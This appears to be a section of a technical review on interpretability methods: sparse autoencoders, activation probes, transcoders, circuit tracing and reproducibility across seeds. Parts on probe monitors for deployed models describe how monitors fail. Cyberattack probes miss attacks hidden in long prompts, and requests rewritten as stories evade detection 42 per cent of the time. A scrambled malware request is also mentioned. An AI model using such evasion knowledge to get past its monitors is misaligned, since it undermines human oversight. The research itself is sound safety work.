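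However, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that SAE-based probes outperform probes on raw activations when inference compute is limited. The negative result therefore does not hold for every task and SAE, but the 113 datasets behind it are strong evidence against a general advantage for SAE-based probes.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but disputes their relevance. It argues that probing starts from a known concept, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has named, such as an unexpected cause of bias. The distinction is fair, because nobody has labels for an unknown concept, but SAEs may not be the only way to make such discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a highly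 predictive SAE latent responded to punctuation, which led them to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority, after linear probes had outperformed SAE probes in its own tests on detecting harmful requests.

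### Dictionaries built from known attributes

A probe reads out one concept, while a dictionary is meant to decompose the whole activation. If a probe and a dictionary differ in performance, the cause could therefore be the form of the dictionary or the fact that it was trained without labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) separates these two causes by building a dictionary from labels.

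They use a task that GPT-2 small can do and that researchers have studied closely. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues compute one direction, such as

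u(IO = Mary) = average activation when IO is Mary − average activation overall

and reconstruct an activation as the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute. This is a sparse linear dictionary with three active features, but no encoder has to find them because the labels specify which ones are active. To change the expected answer from Mary to Alex, one subtracts u(IO = Mary) and adds u(IO = Alex).

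The reconstructions preserved most of the model's ability to do the task, and edits of this kind changed the chosen attribute while leaving the others mostly unchanged. A sparse linear dictionary can therefore represent what this task requires. The best possible dictionary must do at least as well as this one, so when an SAE with the same number of active latents does worse, the form of the dictionary does not explain the gap.

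Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs of the original ReLU design on two kinds of data:

- SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the relevant information well but were much worse than the supervised dictionary for editing.
- SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both.

The newer gated and TopK designs, trained on task sentences, came close to the supervised dictionary when the edit could replace one latent with another. They did best when an algorithm chose the latents for each edit without using their apparent meanings. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the training method and data.

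The supervised dictionary gets its codes from labels, so its results do not show that a one-pass encoder could find those codes. The sentences also follow a fixed template with only three attributes. Earlier work had already shown that the model uses these attributes, but for most behaviours of a language model, nobody knows which attributes the model uses.

### Where more labels stop helping

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports learning curves for probes that could monitor a deployed model. One probe detects high-stakes situations, such as a conversation about a serious illness. It computes a linear score for each token from Gemma-3-27B's activations and takes a weighted average of the scores.

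Real examples of such conversations are scarce, so developers often have another language model write them. The table shows the average AUC on four test datasets for three training sets. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the first set from the concept alone, and the second from the concept and a description of the kinds of conversation in the test datasets. The third consists of separate conversations from the same sources as the test datasets.

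| Training conversations | Concept only | With description | Same sources as the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| 30 | 0.768 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| 80 | 0.845 | 0.925 | 0.903 |
| 110 | 0.860 | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| 170 | 0.867 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| 350 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| 590 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.961 |

With the concept-only data, adding labels stops improving the probe at about 170 conversations. The AUC then declines slightly, and is 0.842 at 590 conversations. This decline suggests that the probe was learning patterns specific to the generator.

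To see whether a linear probe could do better, Checkervarty trained probes of the same kind on each test distribution, always testing on held-out examples. Their average AUC was 0.981. The shortfall then divides as follows:

| Step | AUC | Difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score to probes trained on each test distribution | 1.000 to 0.981 | 0.019 | Approximation error, wrong labels and remaining estimation error |
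| To generated data with a description | 0.981 to 0.948 | 0.033 | Mostly remaining differences between generated and test text |
| To generated data without a description | 0.948 to 0.842 | 0.106 | Distribution shift that a description can reduce |

So most of the remainder is due to shift rather than approximation error. However, the 0.981 comes from a separate probe for each test dataset, and a single probe for all four might not score as high. In the last column of the learning curve, one probe trained on all four sources reached 0.961 and was still improving, so the approximation error of a shared probe is at most about 0.039.

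The size of the shift depends on which language model generates the data. Concept-only data from three other models gave final AUCs of 0.878 to 0.900, though not all of their curves had levelled off.

### Why some concepts need more labels

Checkervarty repeated the experiment for two other concepts: whether a reply could harm a person and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. To compare the curves, he fitted each with

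A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U the level the curve approaches and k its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half its total improvement. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. With a steepness of 1, a probe with 80 examples would have made 78 per cent of its improvement if m is 22, but only 33 per cent if m is 164.

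The instruction probe needs more data because examples of one failure are little help in detecting others. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a supplied document or answering an earlier question again, and learning to spot refusals hardly helps with the other failures. The next table gives medians for the generated data. A "kind" is one type of conversation, and the transfer AUC is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

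| Concept | Half-gain size, one kind only | Half-gain size, mixed data | Transfer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 11 | 117 | 0.80 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 0.86 |
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 0.98 |

Any one kind of failure is about equally easy to learn for all three concepts. The instruction probe's need for more examples reflects estimation error rather than a limit of linear probes, since a single probe trained on 300 conversations from the test sources reached an average AUC of 0.969. But more examples help only if they cover the missing kinds. A probe in the synthetic test similarly failed on feature combinations absent from its training data, although the kinds here occur naturally.

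A developer can estimate the need before deployment from the number of kinds K and the transfer AUC T. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the half-gain size for one kind by 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T). For instruction-following, with K = 6 and T = 0.80, this gives a multiplier of 3, but the measured median was about 6, so the rule is only a rough guide.

### Rare positives and larger models

Misbehaviour may be so rare that developers have thousands of ordinary examples and only a few bad ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one positive example to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using all the negatives instead of an equal number raised AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks when there were 1 to 10 positives, but the gain was close to zero with 50 to 150.

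Doubling the number of positive examples with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Synthetic examples reduce estimation error at first, but then the distribution shift they introduce outweighs the benefit.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes on larger Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tended to do better with few positive examples. Checkervarty's results suggest one reason, which is that larger models may mainly make a concept easier to read and so raise scores at every sample size. In his curves, the choice of model explained 7 to 9 per cent of the variation in the level a probe approaches, but only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the half-gain size.

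### From test data to deployment

A small sample from deployment can remove much of the shift. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and then on a few examples from the datasets they wanted to monitor. As few as 32 of these examples improved the probes significantly. Keeping the synthetic data still helped when 256 were available.

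*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the effect of distribution shift from that of probe capacity. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, because storing and loading activations from prompts of up to a million tokens takes a lot of resources, and then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts.

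| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It misses 88 per cent of long attacks when trained without long prompts and 1 per cent when trained with them, so the design had enough capacity and the failure was due to distribution shift. The alarm threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts, may explain part of the failure. There were no false alarms, which suggests that the threshold was too high for long prompts.

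Training on long prompts took 22 times as many resources. The probe in the last row avoids most of that increase by averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and using the highest average, so the surrounding text does not dilute a short attack. Choosing a better probe family can therefore reduce the effect of a shift without new data.

Some differences between training and deployment have little effect on probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing batch size and numerical precision moved probe accuracy on prompts by less than half a percentage point. Deliberate attempts to evade a probe are much harder to handle. When Gemini rewrote attack requests as stories, the windowed probe missed 42 per cent of them. Kramár and colleagues trained no probe on such rewrites, so it is unknown whether more varied training data would fix this failure as it did for long prompts.

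## Transcoders and the errors of a replaced computation

Probes and SAEs describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder describes what a layer does with it. The layer is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a language model that processes each word position separately. (Attention, the other main part, moves information between positions.)

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, ran the first detailed tests. They wanted to trace how features in one layer produce features in a later one. SAEs make this difficult because the MLPs in between are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on another changes from input to input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j at the same position is

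zᵢ · (dᵢ · wⱼ)

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ its decoder direction and wⱼ the encoder weights of latent j. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The product dᵢ · wⱼ is fixed after training, so a researcher can read connections from the weights. By combining such connections with activation strengths, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out that one latent in GPT-2 small responds to semicolons in academic citations, before they looked at any text that activated it.

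### The split for a function

Write the layer as a function g, so that its output is y = g(x). Leaving out the bias, the risk of a transcoder is

R(D, e) = average of ‖g(x) − D e(x)‖²

Let (D°, e°) be the best transcoder with m latents, at most k of them active, and a one-pass encoder. Let (Dₙ, eₙ) be the one with the lowest loss on n training activations, and (D̂, ê) the one that training returns. Then

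R(D̂, ê) = R(D°, e°) + [R(Dₙ, eₙ) − R(D°, e°)] + [R(D̂, ê) − R(Dₙ, eₙ)]

These are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. Approximation error is now the failure of a sparse one-layer map to match the layer's function.

The split has no inference error term. For an SAE, that term came from comparing the encoder with a solver that finds the best code for each x. The equivalent solver for a transcoder would minimise ‖g(x) − Dz‖² over z, but it needs g(x), which requires running the original layer first. The resulting code would describe the layer's output without explaining how the layer computes that output from x.

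A small example shows how this would distort the accounting. Let x be a single number and g(x) = |x|, and suppose the dictionary has one latent with direction 1. A solver that receives the output returns z = |x| and makes no error. A one-pass encoder ReLU(wx + c) is monotonic in x, so it cannot match |x|. Under the SAE's accounting, the entire error would be inference error. But it is approximation error, because the transcoder has too few latents for the function. Adding a second latent removes the error, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

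A researcher can still measure one part of the SAE's inference error, the gap between ê and the best encoder of the same form, by holding D̂ fixed and training the encoder further. The error due to the encoder's form now counts as approximation error. A deeper encoder might reduce it, but the connections between latents would then no longer be simple products of weights.

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

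Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and SAEs on the outputs of the same MLPs. They replaced one MLP at a time and measured the language model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs, and their advantage seemed to grow in the larger models. The comparison may favour transcoders, because both tools used a learning rate tuned on transcoders. In a blind test of 50 latents of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

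*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs on a model whose MLP outputs are sparse sums of known directions, so that the correct dictionary is available to both. The transcoder did better on every metric, at 4 and 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, even though an SAE receives its target as input and a transcoder does not. One possible reason is that the model itself selects the active directions from x, while an SAE has to infer them from a sum in which they overlap, which is where its inference error arises.

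The ranking does not hold on the synthetic benchmark of Tang and colleagues, where TopK SAEs recovered far more of the true features than transcoders did. The two testbeds generate their data differently, and neither is known to resemble a real MLP more closely than the other.

### A limit on rank

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) attributes some of a transcoder's approximation error to its low rank. As long as the same k latents stay active, a transcoder is a linear map of rank at most k. With 32 active latents, small changes in the input can move the output in at most 32 independent directions. A ReLU MLP is also linear within each small region, but its rank there is relatively high.

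More latents do not raise this limit, which depends on k, and neither does more data. Paulo and colleagues therefore add a linear path that bypasses the latents:

T(x) = D TopK(Wx + c) + Vx + b

The matrix V can have full rank, so this "skip transcoder" can reproduce a purely linear layer without using any latents.

All three tools had the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B in automated interpretability tests and the increase in the language model's loss when a tool's output replaces an MLP's output.

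| Model and active latents | Accuracy: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
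| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders did better than SAEs on latent descriptions but not on the language model's loss. Doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 raised the loss, although a transcoder with more active latents should be able to do at least as well. The rise may be due to optimisation error or to the difference between the squared error that training minimises and the language model's loss.

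The skip transcoder did best on both measures, but part of its lower error comes from shifting computation into V, which no latent describes. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting V to later work. They also found about as much feature absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, which is expected because both share a sparsity objective.

### Replacing every layer

Circuit analysis requires transcoders for all layers at once. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

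ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the code computed at layer ℓ, and each pair of layers has its own decoder. If several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, the CLT can represent all their contributions with one latent.

As CLTs trained on an 18-layer research model grew larger, their reconstruction error fell while the number of active latents stayed about the same. The largest had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest CLT trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7 per cent.

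Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's output gives a replacement model that runs on its own. The largest one for the research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which has many tokens that are easy to predict.

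### Influence that starts in an error node

Agreement of 50 per cent is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adds the reconstruction error back at every layer, which restores the original MLP outputs. The local model matches the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

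The added errors appear in the resulting graph as unexplained error nodes, and two scores measure how much they matter. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or prompt words instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that one can trace all the way back to the prompt. For one example prompt, with 10 million latents in each case, the scores were:

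| Tool | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the CLT, 39 per cent of the influence began in error nodes, compared with 63 per cent with separate transcoders, although their completeness scores were almost equal. Path length probably explains the difference. In another example graph, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps the fraction of influence given by the completeness score, the fraction left at the end is 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 with the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 with separate transcoders. These are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

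Averaged over many prompts, both scores improved with the number of latents, with diminishing returns. Switching from separate transcoders to a CLT helped more than adding latents did. Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, and pruned nodes then count as errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

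Unusual text can make the errors much larger. When a user asked Haiku for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being far from the CLT's training distribution.

The scores also don't measure anything that happens in attention, which the method holds fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that follows "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Even a CLT with no reconstruction error would leave this unexplained.

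### How errors compound

In the full replacement model, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. A language model keeps a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Let x_ℓ be this total before layer ℓ in the original and x̂_ℓ in the replacement, with δ_ℓ = x̂_ℓ − x_ℓ. For separate transcoders T_ℓ, and leaving out attention,

δ_ℓ₊₁ = δ_ℓ + [T_ℓ(x̂_ℓ) − T_ℓ(x_ℓ)] + [T_ℓ(x_ℓ) − g_ℓ(x_ℓ)]

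The last bracket is the ordinary transcoder error, which training reduces. The middle bracket is the transcoder's response to error in its input. Training uses only activations from the original model, so it does not directly constrain this response.

The research model has 17 MLPs. If each transcoder adds an error of the same length and the middle brackets are zero, the total error is about 4 times one layer's error when the errors point in unrelated directions, and 17 times when they all align. If each layer also amplifies the incoming error by 5 per cent (an invented figure), the total for aligned errors rises to 26 times one layer's error. The transcoders can therefore replace the whole model poorly even when the error at every layer is low.

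Ameisen and colleagues measured a related effect in local replacement models, where the reconstruction error is zero until someone changes an activation. They made the same change in the original model and in its local replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew with each subsequent layer.

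Larger CLTs had better reconstruction but did not reduce this error. The direction of the response was about as accurate at every size, or slightly worse in the largest, and its magnitude was further off in larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is a normalisation step which the local replacement holds fixed.

Coarser predictions were more accurate. A test on 20 prompts switched off each latent in the graph and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between the graph's predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72.

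### The right output by another mechanism

These tests concern what Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as preliminary, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can be unfaithful with almost no output error. In his example, the original layer computes the absolute value of each input number separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds the right solution, with the latents ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ).

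Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that responds to p and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original layer does not treat p specially. The new latent appears because the correct solution needs three active latents on p, while a solution using the new latent needs only that one. Olah found that such latents form when repetition and sparsity pressure are both present, and that the product of the two determines how strongly they form.

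Take λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose the ordinary latents are off. At p, the extra latent has strength 1 and the output is exactly right. At 0.9p its strength is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7p instead of 0.9p. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, reveals the fault at p itself. On the first three coordinates they are:

| | Original layer | Transcoder |
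|---|---|---|
| Output at p | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Jacobian at p, row 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Jacobian at p, row 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Jacobian at p, row 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The squared output error is 0 and the squared Jacobian error is 6. Each output depends only on its own input in the original, but on all three inputs in the transcoder.

The three error terms do not detect this fault because they all measure output error on the training distribution. As with feature absorption, the wrong solution scores better on the sparsity objective. More data from the same distribution would not help, since p would still make up 5 per cent of it. Fresh data would help only if p were common in the original sample by accident. Replaying a stored buffer of 40 million activations is unlikely to make p this common, because each activation makes up only one part in 40 million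 of the training data. Common boilerplate text, such as software licences, is a more plausible cause.

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss:

‖J_g − J_T‖²

Calculating full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, so he multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, this removed the extra latent, though some of the ordinary latents remained slightly distorted.

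Different training data should have a similar effect. The original layer is available, so a researcher can compute g for inputs that no text produces. If training adds small random noise to each x and uses g at the noisy point as the target, the expected loss gains a term proportional to the squared Jacobian difference, provided the output error is already small. The transcoder would also be trained on some of the input errors that occur in a full replacement model. Real errors are not random noise, however, so adding noise might help less than the formula suggests.

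In a language model, a transcoder can't match the original's Jacobian exactly, and an exact match isn't clearly desirable. By the rank argument, a plain transcoder with k active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most k. Olah also expects superposition to blur the original's Jacobian. If the model spreads one feature over 10 neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian would have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are irrelevant to it. A transcoder can also artificially improve the match by learning latents that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian while hardly reducing sparsity.

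CLTs can also be unfaithful because their sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's decoders. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, whereas using four separate latents can incur up to four times the penalty. The objective therefore favours one early latent over a chain of later ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage for reading the graph, but note that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents also reinforced each other along the path, an interaction the CLT's graph hides if it also occurs in the original model.

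### Artefacts of fitting a function

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the way networks compute functions creates structure that misleads tools such as SAEs. For example, an MLP with 10 ReLU neurons might approximate x² for a single number x. The next layer uses only one direction in the neurons' activation space, the combination that gives x². The other nine directions are by-products of the approximation, but they also vary with x. An SAE trained on the neurons has to reconstruct all ten directions, and its latents will probably not include the one the next layer uses.

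In this small case, a researcher can read the answer from the output weights. The larger example has 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, each spread over 10 neurons, so the by-products of different functions overlap. A by-product might still look meaningful because it varies with the inputs of a real function. A researcher would then find many latents that almost make sense and interact with the next layer in complicated ways.

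One reader replied that transcoders could still find x². Transcoders do avoid part of the problem. Their target is the combined output of the 10 neurons, so the nine unused directions do not enter the loss. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that transcoders are a step in the right direction because they use information about the computation, but they expect ordinary transcoders to struggle because x² is not a ReLU.

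A sum of ReLU latents is piecewise linear, so it has approximation error when it replaces a curve such as x². If it joins points on the curve at equal steps between −1 and 1, its largest error with n pieces is 1/n². The error is 0.01 with ten pieces and 0.0025 with twenty, so accuracy requires several latents for one function. A plain ReLU latent also stays active past its threshold, so many latents are active near the ends of the range. The artefacts then appear as extra latents instead of extra directions, and more data does not remove them.

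Another reader pointed out that if activations lie on a curve and the layer only rotates them, a transcoder would still divide the curve into separate latents. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this too. A skip connection could avoid this by performing the rotation without any latents, but it would not help with x².

Some latents may be closer to the model's own units than these examples suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". The artefact argument is weaker for such latents, though a faithful copy of a neuron may be no easier to interpret than the neuron itself.

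### Size and data have not been separated

Ameisen and colleagues trained larger CLTs for more steps, almost in proportion to the number of latents, and they say that the gains reflect both changes. The gains therefore do not show how much a larger dictionary contributes by itself. When steps grow this way, the data term in a law like the one that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to SAEs becomes another power of the number of latents, so one cannot separate it from the size term using only a curve of error against size. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues made a third change by also raising the sparsity penalty with size.

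Google DeepMind's more recent collection has the opposite gap, since it varies width and sparsity but not the amount of training data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) includes transcoders for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, the transcoders have 16k, 64k or 256k latents and a target of 10, 50 or 150 active latents, with and without skip connections. The two smallest models also have CLTs with 256k and 512k latents. Skip connections lowered the unexplained variance at a given sparsity for both transcoders and CLTs.

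Researchers have varied the size and training data of SAEs independently, but no published study appears to have done so for transcoders. Such a study would be feasible on a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on a billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, so a grid of twelve runs up to that size would take at most about 2,500 hours. To be informative about circuits, the study would have to measure responses to changed activations as well as reconstruction error, because the two did not improve together in Anthropic's CLTs.

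## How much results change between repeated runs

Researchers usually train an interpretability tool once and interpret what they get. Repeating the fit shows how much of the result depends on chance. Chance enters through the sample of activations and through the random seed, which sets the tool's initial weights. If T is a numerical result, such as an absorption score, its variance over samples S and seeds splits into

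Var(T) = Var_S(E[T | S]) + E_S(Var[T | S])

Var_S(E[T | S]) is the estimation variance, which is how much the seed-averaged result varies from one sample to another. It shrinks as sample size grows. E_S(Var[T | S]) is the variance between seeds on a fixed sample, averaged over samples. It is above zero when training can end in different solutions, either because the objective ranks them equally or because some runs stop at a local optimum. Larger samples do not necessarily reduce this variance.

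Neither term shows whether the result is right. If θ is the true value, then

average of (T − θ)² = (E[T] − θ)² + Var(T)

and repeated runs reveal only the variance. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1. One SAE reports 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and another reports 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented figures). The more repeatable SAE has a mean squared error of 0.0101, four times the other's 0.0025. Feature absorption and the mixed latents that result from too low an L0 can likewise recur in every run, because the objective favours them.

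### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the initial weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but unrelated directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.2.

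Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. They then trained seven more and found that about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Latents therefore differ greatly in how repeatable they are, and training a few more SAEs does not find all the features that a single run misses.

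The shared fraction depended on the set-up:

- It fell as the dictionary grew. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, it was 30 per cent.
- It fell as the number of active latents k rose.
- It rose with longer training.
- It was higher for ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Architecture helps explain why earlier results looked better. Paulo and Belrose cite work on GPT-2 in which over 90 per cent of latents recurred, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported robust training across two seeds. The seed changed both the initial weights and the text samples, so the comparison could not have shown which of them caused any disagreement.

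Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters embedded in longer words. So a convincing description does not show that another run would find the same latent.

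Common latents usually recurred, and rare ones usually did not. Both SAEs were trained on the same examples of each rare feature, so a difference in data cannot explain why only one learned it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss. This problem is familiar in statistics, where Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that gradient-based methods can get trapped near poor local minima even when the data are sufficient for recovery.

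### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with the data in the same order for every run. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per input. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

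The average latent recurred in about 75 per cent of runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but this test ignores encoder directions and uses dictionaries half as wide. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues then varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and levelled off at about 8 per cent. Longer runs have both more data and more optimisation steps, so more of either seems unlikely to remove the remaining instability in this set-up.

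Results may differ between runs partly because the runs find the same subspace but divide it differently. The unstable latents of different SAEs lie mostly in nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 with directions spread over the whole space and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowded subspaces are enough to make latents unstable, but not that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

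Explained variance would hardly reveal the problem, because unstable latents contribute little to it. They are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this by switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but reconstruction and next-word prediction still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones. Unstable latents therefore matter little for good reconstruction, but a researcher who publishes a claim about a particular latent needs to consider whether it is stable.

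Repeated runs can also show that an apparent success is false. On a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automated interpretability scores could still be high.

### The price of consistency

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAE designs on the same layer:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
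|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

At about the same sparsity, the ReLU SAE is by far the most repeatable, but the fraction of variance it explains is 0.059 lower than TopK's. Its L1 penalty also makes the activations of active latents too small, so its estimates have low variance between runs but are biased. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity limits, explains a fraction 0.016 lower than TopK's. JumpReLU can match a TopK SAE's reconstruction with far fewer unstable latents if it uses 93 active latents instead of 80.

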